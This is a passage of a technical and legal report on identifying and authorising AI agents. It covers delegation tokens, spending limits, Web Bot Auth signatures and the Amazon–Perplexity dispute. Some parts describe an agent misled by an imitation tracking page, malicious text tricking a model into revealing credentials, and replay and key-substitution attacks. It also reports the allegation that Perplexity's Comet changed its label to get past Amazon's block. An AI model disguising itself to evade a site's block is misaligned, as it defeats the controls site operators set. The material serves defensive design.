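| Running process | The copy of the payment agent that handled this order | A short-lived certificate | Often minutes or hours |
| Delegated authority | Permission to refund this order | A token that names the agent and its principal | Until the grant expires |

An investigator can learn little about one level from evidence about another. Two companies can run the same model with different instructions, and one company can run thousands of copies of the same configured agent at once. To find the responsible person, the investigator mainly needs evidence of delegated authority, but also has to know which running copy used that authority.

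Agents have no equivalent of a fingerprint, which is hard to copy and stays the same for life. An operator can copy an agent's files and keys, and can change its instructions between runs. Its behaviour does not reliably identify it either, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Someone else therefore has to establish the agent's identity by issuing it a credential and vouching that the credential belongs to it.

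### Early proposals

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or run. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as past incidents and links to any instance that created this one or was created by it. In one scenario, a user's agent starts several sub-agents that make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

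The recipient of an ID also has to guard against attackers who alter the ID in transit, forge one in another issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures address the first two attacks, but preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and the agent's output. Even with these protections, users could lend their IDs to others, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a follow-up, warns that attackers could steal them. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments and wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs.

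*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the link between an agent and its user. Its design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user and comes from the service where the user logs in. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and can set limits and an expiry time. A website that checks all three can confirm that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do.

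South and colleagues also argue that plain-language limits are too ambiguous to enforce by themselves. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into structured rules, such as a list of folders the agent may read, and that the user check the translation. The refund case depends on this kind of translation.

### Credentials for a running process

Much of the later work adapts standards that companies already use for ordinary software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software. The proposal began as an individual draft at the IETF. According to the draft's IETF page, a working group has since adopted it and replaced it with a new version.

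They recommend an existing standard called SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which gives each workload a name within its company's systems. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, a program that implements the standard. For the payment agent, it would work as follows:

1. The agent starts and requests an identity from SPIRE.
2. SPIRE checks the machine and the process, including, for example, the user account the process runs under and the hash of its software package. This check is called attestation.
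3. If the results match what the shop registered for the payment agent, SPIRE issues a private key and a short-lived certificate.
4. The agent uses the key to prove its identity when it connects to another service.

Another program on the same machine cannot get the payment agent's certificate just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

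A certificate identifies the program at the other end of a connection. If the payment agent's request passes through a gateway, the gateway may open a new connection, and the payment system then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The agent can still identify itself to the payment system by attaching a token to the request. But many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so SPIFFE advises using certificates wherever possible.

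Proof-of-possession tokens reduce the risk that a stolen token will be misused. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes one version for OAuth. The issuer ties the token to the agent's public key, and the agent signs every request with the matching private key. A thief needs both the token and the private key to use the token.

Protecting the private key is essential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate program that signs on the agent's behalf and can keep the key in a security chip. If a task moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential, so nobody has to copy the key. Kasselman and colleagues would also withhold all credentials from the language model, because malicious text could cause it to disclose them.

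### Naming the user and the agent separately

A SPIFFE certificate can identify the payment agent, but it does not name the manager who authorised the refund. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a way to tie the agent's credentials to the manager. The agent presents the manager's token and its own to an authorisation server, which issues a new token for the service the agent needs to use.

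The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it names only the manager, and the service cannot tell the manager from the agent. With delegation, it has a "sub" field for the manager and a separate "act" field for the agent. A further exchange can add another agent. After the service agent hands over the refund, the relevant part of the token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "manager",
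  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "service-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the agent currently acting, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. Delegation is better for an audit because impersonation would make the three refunds look like the manager's own work.

However, a service deciding whether to allow a request must ignore earlier agents in the chain, which the standard calls "informational only". Jones and colleagues also let the authorisation server decide whether to issue a token that names both parties. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six formats for doing this.

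### Tokens that carry the whole chain

A capability token contains the permission itself, and its holder can pass on a narrower version without going back to the issuer. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, applies this idea to agents. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol, which Prakash published in March. For a chain of several agents, the token is a series of signed blocks:

- The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block. It sets the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default.
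- Each agent that delegates work adds a block naming the next agent, the purpose and the permissions it passes on.
- The last agent can add a block with its own report of the result and the cost, which nobody else has to verify.

The protocol enforces scope attenuation, the rule that each step in a delegation chain may narrow permissions but never widen them. If the service agent is only allowed to issue refunds, it cannot give the payment agent permission to change customers' addresses. The service receiving the token can check every signature and limit without contacting an authorisation server.

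Prakash found that the checks add very little delay. Verifying a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond, and the token was under 2.5 kilobytes. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time of about 2.7 seconds.

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Repeating the same attack adds little information, so this is closer to six successful tests than 600. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks. It missed an agent that delegated too many times and one that left out the purpose of a delegation, but ordinary tokens have no rules about either. All the tests ran on one computer, without real users. They show that the software enforces its rules against simple attacks, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

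Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are another way to name agents. The owner creates a DID from a public key, without a central registry, and proves control of it with the private key. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the owner. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) that DIDs suit agents that operators copy and retire quickly across platforms with no shared registry. DIDs make an identity portable, but Prakash objects that a recipient still needs some outside reason to trust it. DIDs would add little for a shop whose agents deal with one known payment company.

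### The refund case, hop by hop

The shop's rule is €200 per order. Suppose the manager, when setting up the service agent's credential, entered the limit as €200 per payment.

| Hop | Permission or request | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to service agent | Refund any order, up to €200 per payment, for eight hours | The manager has the authority to grant this |
| Service agent to payment agent | Refund this order only, up to €200 per payment, for 30 minutes | Narrower, because it covers one order and less time |
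| Payment agent to payment system | Refund €160 on this order, three times | Each payment is below €200 |

Every signature is genuine and every step narrows the grant or stays within it, yet the customer receives €480. Scope attenuation compares each permission with the one before it, and neither permission here limits the total. If each payment may be up to *L*, *n* payments may add up to *nL*, so three payments could have come to €600. The token does not limit the number of payments.

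AIP would not catch the problem either, because its spending ceiling applies to each token separately. Prakash explicitly leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. Agents do exceed their budgets in practice, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 such incidents.

The shop can repair this with a cumulative limit per order, which the payment system checks when money moves. If *T* is the amount already refunded on the order and *x* is the new request, the system approves the request only if

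*T* + *x* ≤ €200.

The first refund passes, since 0 + 160 = 160. The second and third fail, since each would bring the total to 160 + 160 = 320. The remaining €320 then needs a manager's approval.

The system must keep one total for each order. If it kept a separate total for each token, the service agent could start three payment agents and give each a €200 token. The system must also check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could both be checked against a total of zero and pass.

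The connection may also fail after the payment system sends an instruction to the bank, in which case nobody may know for a while whether the money has moved. The system should count the payment as spent until there is confirmation that the money has not moved. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats a budget as a resource that agents use up, and counts payments with uncertain outcomes as part of what they have used.

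*Token Budgets* describes a different fix, written in the programming language Rust. When one agent gives part of its budget to another, it loses the right to spend that part. This prevents two agents in one program from spending the same money, but any code with permission to create budgets could still create a second €200 for the same order. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure keeps cumulative limits for the whole chain, and the agents cannot change them. For refunds, the safest choice is probably a check in the payment system, since every payment passes through that system.

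The chain also helps an investigator find the mistake. In this case, the error in the limit was in the manager's original grant, made before either agent acted. That doesn't settle who was to blame, because the shop may have given the manager a form with no field for a limit per order, and the agents may have had the correct rule in their instructions.

### What a valid credential does not establish

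A valid signature does not prove that the declared model generated a request. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid DID and a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model.

An operator can check more of the agent before letting it act. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, a tool's code and a hash of the agent's instructions with approved versions. In its tests, these checks raised the share of attacks that failed from 0% to 100% when the attacker swapped the model, from 81% to 100% when the attacker tampered with a tool, and from 27% to 100% when the attacker replaced the instructions. The 27% failed without the check because the model refused to comply.

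Such checks are only as trustworthy as the computer that performs them. Some processors can measure the software they are running and sign the result with a key that nobody can extract. An outsider can then verify the software without trusting the operator's other programs, but must still trust the hardware.

This doesn't help much when another company runs the model on its own servers and provides no such evidence. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a fallback for coding agents, in which a tester gives the agent a set of tasks and compares its behaviour with samples from known models. A mismatch is a reason to question the provider, but a match does not prove which weights the provider is running.

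Even a correctly identified agent running the approved model may have been misled. The service agent's credentials remained valid after it opened the imitation tracking page, and proof of possession would not have helped, because the genuine agent was signing the requests. Malicious instructions in a source can mislead an agent in the same way. Whatever the agent believed, a cumulative limit would at least have capped the loss on this order at €200 unless a manager approved more.

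### Revocation and shared keys

If the manager notices the first payment and withdraws the service agent's permission, the payment agent may still be able to make the other two. Jones and colleagues note that a token obtained through an exchange has no tight link to the original. Cancelling the manager's token therefore does not necessarily cancel the tokens the agents derived from it.

The usual answer is to make credentials expire quickly. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts SPIFFE, explains that a thief can use a stolen key to impersonate a workload only until the key expires. AIP likewise relies on tokens that last less than an hour. It also lets an agent's operator publish a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's software does not enforce checks of that list.

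An hour is a long time for an agent that can make three payments in a few seconds. The OpenID Foundation has a protocol that immediately warns services when someone withdraws access, but it works only with services that subscribe to the warnings. For payments, the shop could have its payment system look up the manager's original grant each time and refuse if the manager has withdrawn it. This gives up one advantage of capability tokens, that a service can check them without contacting anyone. The extra lookup seems worthwhile for a refund but may not be for a web search. Procedures for companies in general are less settled, and Booth and colleagues list key revocation among their open questions.

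Shared keys make it harder to trace an agent's actions and to revoke its access. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. Only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. If the shop's two agents shared a key, the payment company could not tell which agent had requested the refunds, or whether an employee with the same key had. Revoking the key would also shut out every agent and employee using it.

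Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern", meaning a common but bad solution. When an older service accepts only fixed keys, the shop can keep the key in a vault, a separate program that makes the call for the agent. The agent never receives the key, and the vault can record which agent requested each call. The payment company would still see a single caller, so an investigator would also need the vault's records.

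### Chains that cross organisations

These problems grow when a chain leaves the company where it started. If the payment agent belonged to the payment company instead of the shop, the payment company would have to decide whether to trust the shop's authorisation server, and both companies would have to agree on what a permission such as "refund" means. Otsuka and colleagues found no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so a program cannot reliably check whether one company's permission is narrower than another's. They also found no standard in production use that lets every service along a chain trace the chain back to the original person.

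Several groups are working on parts of the problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent users and agents in different kinds of OAuth token, but the April version was an individual draft due to expire on 1 November. Until companies adopt a common standard, they can agree by contract whose signatures they accept, what each permission means, how to report a withdrawal and how long each side keeps its records.

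The token could contain a staff number instead of the manager's name, which only the shop could match to a person. This would protect the manager's privacy, but the payment company would have to rely on the shop's records. The shop would have to restrict access to the list of staff numbers and keep it for as long as someone might dispute a payment, even if the manager has left.

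## Recognising an agent on the open web

The shop and its payment company can agree by contract whose signatures they accept, but a website has no such contract with an agent it has never dealt with. Suppose the service agent visits the real carrier's website to look up the missing parcel. The carrier has to decide whether to answer the page request without knowing which agent sent it.

Websites make this decision constantly. Fortune (2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June, according to Cloudflare, an internet security company that millions of websites use. Bots here include all automated programs, such as search engine crawlers. The French technology group Thales put the share at 53% in its 2026 report, but says bots overtook people in 2023. No company can see the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites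 data from HUMAN Security showing that agent traffic grew very quickly in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of the total.

### Why labels, address lists and shared secrets fail

Browsers and other programs usually send a User-Agent string, a short label that names the software, with each request. Any program can copy another program's label. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that one label often has to serve two purposes. An agent that uses the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, while also trying to let the site know that it is an agent.

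A site can also check a request's IP address against a list that the agent's operator publishes. However, many operators rent computers from cloud companies, which own the addresses. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) notes that several tenants may share an address and that cloud companies reassign addresses over time, so a list soon goes out of date. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous use.

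A third option is for the agent to share a secret, such as a password, with each site. This can work between a few partners, but an agent that might visit any site would have to arrange a secret with every site beforehand. The site's logs also would not prove that the agent sent a request, because the site knows the secret too and could have produced the request itself.

### How Web Bot Auth works

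The Web Bot Auth protocol lets an agent sign its requests. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. The adopted version, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is still a draft and expires on 5 March 2027. The work is behind schedule, since the specifications were due for final review on 30 April 2026, according to the online explainer *web-bot-auth*.

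The protocol works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a web address (URL) that it controls.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request, and includes the URL in the request.
3. The site fetches the public key from that URL, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site decides what to do with the request under its own rules.

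The site can do the checking itself or leave it to a proxy that receives requests on its behalf. Neither side needs to have dealt with the other before.

Meunier and Major give a sample request in which an agent asks for a page at origin.example.com. The signature information is in three headers (labelled lines sent with a request) called Signature, Signature-Input and Signature-Agent. A shared label, "sig", links them.

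| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET, /path/to/resource | The page the agent wants. The signature does not cover this. |
| Host | origin.example.com | The site the agent is visiting |
| Signature | A placeholder | The signature itself |
| Signature-Input: list of signed parts | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The agent signed the site's domain and the location of its own keys |
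| Signature-Input: created | 1700000000 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Signature-Input: expires | 1700011111 | The time after which the site should reject the signature |
| Signature-Input: keyid | A shortened hash | A hash of the public key, which identifies the key to use |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature, so that the site can ignore signatures made for other uses |
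| Signature-Agent | signer.example.com | Where the site can find the agent's public keys |

The signature is valid for 11,111 seconds (1,700,011,111 − 1,700,000,000), or about three hours and five minutes. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

Including the site's domain in an agent's signature offers some protection against hostile websites. If the service agent had signed its request to the imitation tracking page, whoever ran the page would have received a valid signature. They could not have used it to pose as the agent on the carrier's real site, because the signature would have covered the imitation page's domain. But signing would not have warned the agent that the page was an imitation, since the protocol only identifies agents to websites.

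### Replay

In a replay attack, someone copies a signed request and sends it again. The sample request is vulnerable to this because the signature does not cover the request's method, path or content. For the next three hours, anyone who copied the headers could attach them to a different request to the same site. If the original request looked up a parcel, an attacker could use its headers in a request to change the delivery address, and the signature would still pass the check.

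An encrypted connection hides the headers from strangers, but a proxy between the agent and the site can read them, as can anyone with access to logs containing them. Agents can limit how a copied signature can be reused by signing more of the request. A signature that covers the method and path works for only one type of request to one page. To protect the content as well, the agent has to add a hash of it and sign the hash. Meunier and Major do not require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to protect.

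A site can also ask the agent to include a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, in each request. The site can then reject any request that repeats a nonce. As with the refund limit, the site must check and record each nonce in a single step. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces, which is why Cloudflare advises agents to use such short expiry times.

### Changing keys, and looking them up safely

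Operators need to replace their keys from time to time. They publish the new key next to the old one, switch to it and later remove the old one. The agent's identifier is the URL where the site found the keys, so the site still recognises the agent after the change.

If a thief steals a private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the URL, but sites will accept the stolen key until they next refresh their copies. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day (86,400 seconds). The protocol has no way to warn sites sooner. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster, but these help only against copied signatures, because a thief who has the private key can keep signing new requests.

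A site must also look up each key together with its URL. Suppose the carrier trusts an agent that publishes its keys at travel.example:

1. An attacker publishes a key at attacker.example and sends the carrier a properly signed request. The carrier fetches the key and stores it.
2. The attacker signs a second request with the same key but gives travel.example as the location of the keys.
3. If the carrier searches its stored keys by keyid alone, it finds the attacker's key, and the signature passes. The carrier then records a visit from travel.example.

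The owner of travel.example could not detect or stop this, because the carrier never contacted the travel.example server. If the carrier instead searches for the attacker's key under travel.example, it finds nothing. The carrier can then fetch the real list of keys from travel.example, see that the key is not there and refuse to attribute the request to that agent.

The site cannot fetch the keys when the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as "unverified", separately from "verified" and "invalid". A failed fetch is not evidence of forgery, and an auditor who later reads the site's logs needs to distinguish failed fetches from forgeries.

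### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. That comparison is slightly too generous, because the signature identifies only a URL. Someone could register a domain that looks like a well-known company's, publish keys there and produce valid signatures.

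An operator can also replace a URL that has a bad reputation with a new one. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A list of agents to admit is therefore more useful to a site than a list of agents to block, because a blocked agent can change its URL, while an admitted agent has a reason to keep it.

The signature may also identify the wrong party for the site's purposes. Many agents browse through a remote browser that another company runs for thousands of customers. If the service agent used one, the carrier would probably trace the signature to the browser company, not the shop. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which servers see intermediaries but not the users behind them. A site that blocks an intermediary because of one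 abusive user also blocks all of the intermediary's other users.

The draft allows the agent and the remote browser to sign the same request separately. The carrier could then see that the browser had forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. Proof of that authority has to come from elsewhere, such as a delegation token. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports on a Hashed User ID that would let a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the other users. However, an ID that stayed the same for long could also let a site track one person's visits. Meunier and Major advise against tying signing keys to individuals for a similar reason.

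The carrier could reasonably let any agent look up a parcel, with a limit on requests from each URL. A valid signature alone should not be enough to change a delivery address.

### Agent cards and registries

A URL gives a site little information about an unfamiliar agent. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose that operators publish a card, a short file that describes the agent in a standard format. The proposal is an individual draft, last updated on 27 October, that the working group has not adopted.

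A card can include the agent's name, a contact address, the location of its keys and its purpose. It can also state how many requests to expect, whether a user or the operator's schedule triggers them, and whether the agent obeys robots.txt, the file where a site lists what automated visitors may fetch. The draft's sample card describes an invented search bot that collects cat pictures, averages ten requests a second and does not commit to obeying robots.txt.

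A registry is a list of agents, usually as links to their cards or keys. Sites can use it to find agents they have not yet encountered and to load keys in advance. But a listing is only as reliable as the checks the registry's maintainer carried out. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may submit someone else's details.

Everything on a card about the agent's conduct is the operator's claim, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites to treat it as verified behaviour. A site can check some claims against its own logs, such as the number of requests or whether the agent obeyed robots.txt on that site. It can't observe what happens to the data afterwards. An operator could declare "search" as its purpose and use the pages to train a model, and the signature and card would still pass every technical check. To verify such claims, the site needs someone independent to examine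 the operator and vouch for the result.

Cloudflare already does some vetting. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that operators must apply through a form and comply with Cloudflare's policy before it lists their agents as "signed agents". Cloudflare's public directory also shows the traffic it has observed from each agent. The entry for Cloudflare's own remote browser gives the operator's name and the location of the keys, and marks its access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A site can at least see from this that the operator may not have chosen what the browser does.

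Nemethi, in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signing each request but objects that Cloudflare has made itself the judge of which agents to trust, which benefits its business more than an open web. The objection applies to Cloudflare's programme more than to the protocol, since any site can fetch an agent's keys and check a signature without Cloudflare. But most sites do not have time to investigate thousands of operators, so they will probably rely on a few large companies to do it. Competing registries with published admission rules would reduce that dependence.

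### Who signs, and how much traffic is signed

Several large companies adopted Web Bot Auth well before the IETF group did. Lee announced the first four signed agents, and Rijo gives most of the other dates.

| Company | Use of the protocol | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Accepts signatures as a way to verify bots | July 2025 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT agent), Block (Goose), Browserbase, Anchor Browser | First group that Cloudflare classed as signed agents | August 2025 |
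| Visa and Mastercard | Built agent payment schemes on the same foundation, with Cloudflare | October 2025 |
| Vercel and Shopify | Support the protocol | By October 2025 |
| Google | Published guidance on verifying Google-Agent, which signs some of its requests | May 2026 |
| Amazon (Bedrock AgentCore) | Signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service | By September 2026 |

These entries describe different levels of commitment to signing. Google calls its signing experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks, so an unsigned request labelled Google-Agent could still be genuine. Amazon's single key identifies its service but not the customer whose agent is browsing, though it plans to offer customers separate keys. Browserbase, which runs remote browsers, compares a signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it.

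There seems to be no published measurement of how much agent traffic is signed, or of how often programs impersonate known agents. Cloudflare's 57.5% covers all bots, signed or not. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests are unsigned, and they stress that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, who could be a person, an honest agent or an impostor. Without better figures, a site cannot predict how many legitimate visitors it would lose by admitting only signed agents.

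Sites can try to recognise unsigned agents by fingerprinting, which means inferring a visitor's software from technical traces such as how it connects. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes how researchers sent AI tools to decoy websites and collected their fingerprints. A fingerprint may help a site guess that a visitor is an agent, and perhaps which product it is. For an audit, it is weaker evidence than a signature, because two operators can run the same software and an operator can change its software at any time.

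## Getting agents to identify themselves

Web Bot Auth lets an honest agent show which URL publishes its keys, but it cannot make an agent sign its requests. An agent that expects a website to block it has good reason not to sign. In 2025 Amazon tried to use American anti-hacking law against an agent that did not label its traffic. The attempt has so far failed, and the case shows how else a website can put pressure on agents.

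### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's logged-in account.

Amazon's terms, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, require an agent to identify itself by putting "Agent/" and its name in the User-Agent string of every request. This makes agents that comply easy to block. An agent must also answer truthfully when asked whether it is human, and stay away if Amazon tells it to.

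According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) alleged that Comet had posed as Google Chrome and that, within 24 hours of Amazon blocking it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block.

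The Chrome label alone is weak evidence of disguise, because Comet is built on Chromium, the software Chrome is also built on, and may need such a label for pages to display properly. Changing the label in response to a block would be much stronger evidence.

Perplexity defended the lack of a label on principle. Its blog post *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) argued that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it visits a site with your credentials, permissions and rights. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that a restaurant may refuse to take part. Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a browser or a delivery company. Nobody expects a browser to announce that it filled in an address automatically, but a delivery company would seem dishonest if it pretended to be the diner.

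Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's similar Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found a user's permission was probably not enough to authorize access when Amazon had refused it. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon accounts and required the company to delete customer data they had collected there. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during the appeal.

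### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the judges dealt with the word "accesses":

1. To access a computer is to enter it. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers.
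2. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
3. The Assistant cannot itself break this law, because "whoever" refers to a person and the Assistant is a tool.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute against liability, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The California claim was likely to fail for the same reason as the federal one. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges were also unimpressed by the evidence of harm, finding the argument that the Assistant might not choose the best price weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns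 unconvincing.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents. The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Both of Amazon's claims remain before the district court, because the appeal decided only that they were unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. They also left open claims that were not part of the appeal, such as breach of contract and trespass.

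### What the ruling decides about disclosure

The ruling does not decide whether agents have a duty to identify themselves or a right to hide, because Amazon's claim failed on the earlier question of who had accessed its computers. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* points out that a footnote mentions the alleged change to Comet's label after the block but does not resolve the dispute about it. A court might treat software designed to get around a particular site's block differently from a general tool.

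Another footnote leaves Amazon able to regulate access through its user terms. A website can therefore still require disclosure by contract and may be able to enforce this in court.

The result also depends on where an agent runs. If a company's agent opens web pages on the company's own servers, those servers contact the site, so the company might be the one accessing it. Sites can often recognise these agents because their requests come from data centres, and some agents sign their requests. An agent on a customer's laptop uses the customer's internet address and login. The ruling therefore gives the most protection to the agents that websites find hardest to recognise. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit, which could lead to more agents that run on customers' devices.

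### Who can apply pressure

| Means | Who it can reach | How evasion comes to light | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Companies and people a court can find | Investigations and lawsuits | Legal risk for users and small developers |
| Contract and site terms | Account holders, sellers and business partners | Unusual account activity | They can lose an account over a tool they don't control |
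| Blocking | Any visitor, in any country | Failed challenges and inconsistent technical traces | Extra checks and wrongful blocks |
| Payment networks | Agents that pay through their schemes | Missing or invalid signatures at checkout | Fewer agents to choose from |
| App and model providers | Everyone who uses the provider's product | Unsigned traffic from a product that should sign | They cannot turn the label off |

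Few statutes require an agent to identify itself to a website. The EU requires disclosure to people who deal with an AI, but not to servers. A California law passed in 2018 forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, but a page request does not usually mislead anyone in this way. A new statute could fill the gap for large companies, but an anonymous developer abroad would have little reason to obey it.

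Contracts can be effective. LinkedIn could not use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but it later won its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Amazon has also extended its rules to its sellers. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* describes a contract that requires sellers' agents to identify themselves at all times and stop if Amazon asks.

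But a developer whose software runs on a customer's computer may never have agreed to the site's terms. The customer has, and she could lose her account because of a label she can't see or change. Commenting alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable. He worries that people could face serious legal exposure if they had to check whether they had permission to visit every site.

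Sites can block agents without going to court. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test in which the company's system classed all the undeclared crawling it observed from Perplexity as bot traffic, and none of it passed the system's challenges. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped when a site disallowed it. These results are encouraging for blocking crawlers, but they don't show that a site could detect an agent running in a customer's browser. Amazon says its own block on Comet lasted less than a day.

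Even an accurate detector can stop many people. Suppose 10,000 visitors reach a shop and 200 of them are unlabelled agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 180 agents and 98 people, so about 35% of the flagged visitors would be human.

The company that makes an agent is in the best position to label it, since one decision covers all its users. OpenAI already signs requests from ChatGPT agent. A company that only supplies the model has less control, because the harness sends the web requests. It could require its customers to label their agents, but it would depend on websites to report violations. Nobody can impose such terms on a developer who runs a freely downloadable model in a homemade harness.

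### Making payment depend on identification

Card networks can give agents a reason to identify themselves. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same signatures as Web Bot Auth. Visa first approves an agent and makes its public key available to merchants. The agent signs its requests to a merchant, with one tag for browsing and another for paying. The signature covers the page's path as well as the site's domain, includes a nonce and expires within minutes, so it is much harder to replay than the one in the basic Web Bot Auth sample. The agent can also send signed information that helps the merchant recognise the customer, and a separate signed object with payment details.

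Mastercard's Agent Pay likewise requires agents to register. It gives them "agentic tokens", which stand in for the customer's card number and let the merchant and the bank see that an agent is paying.

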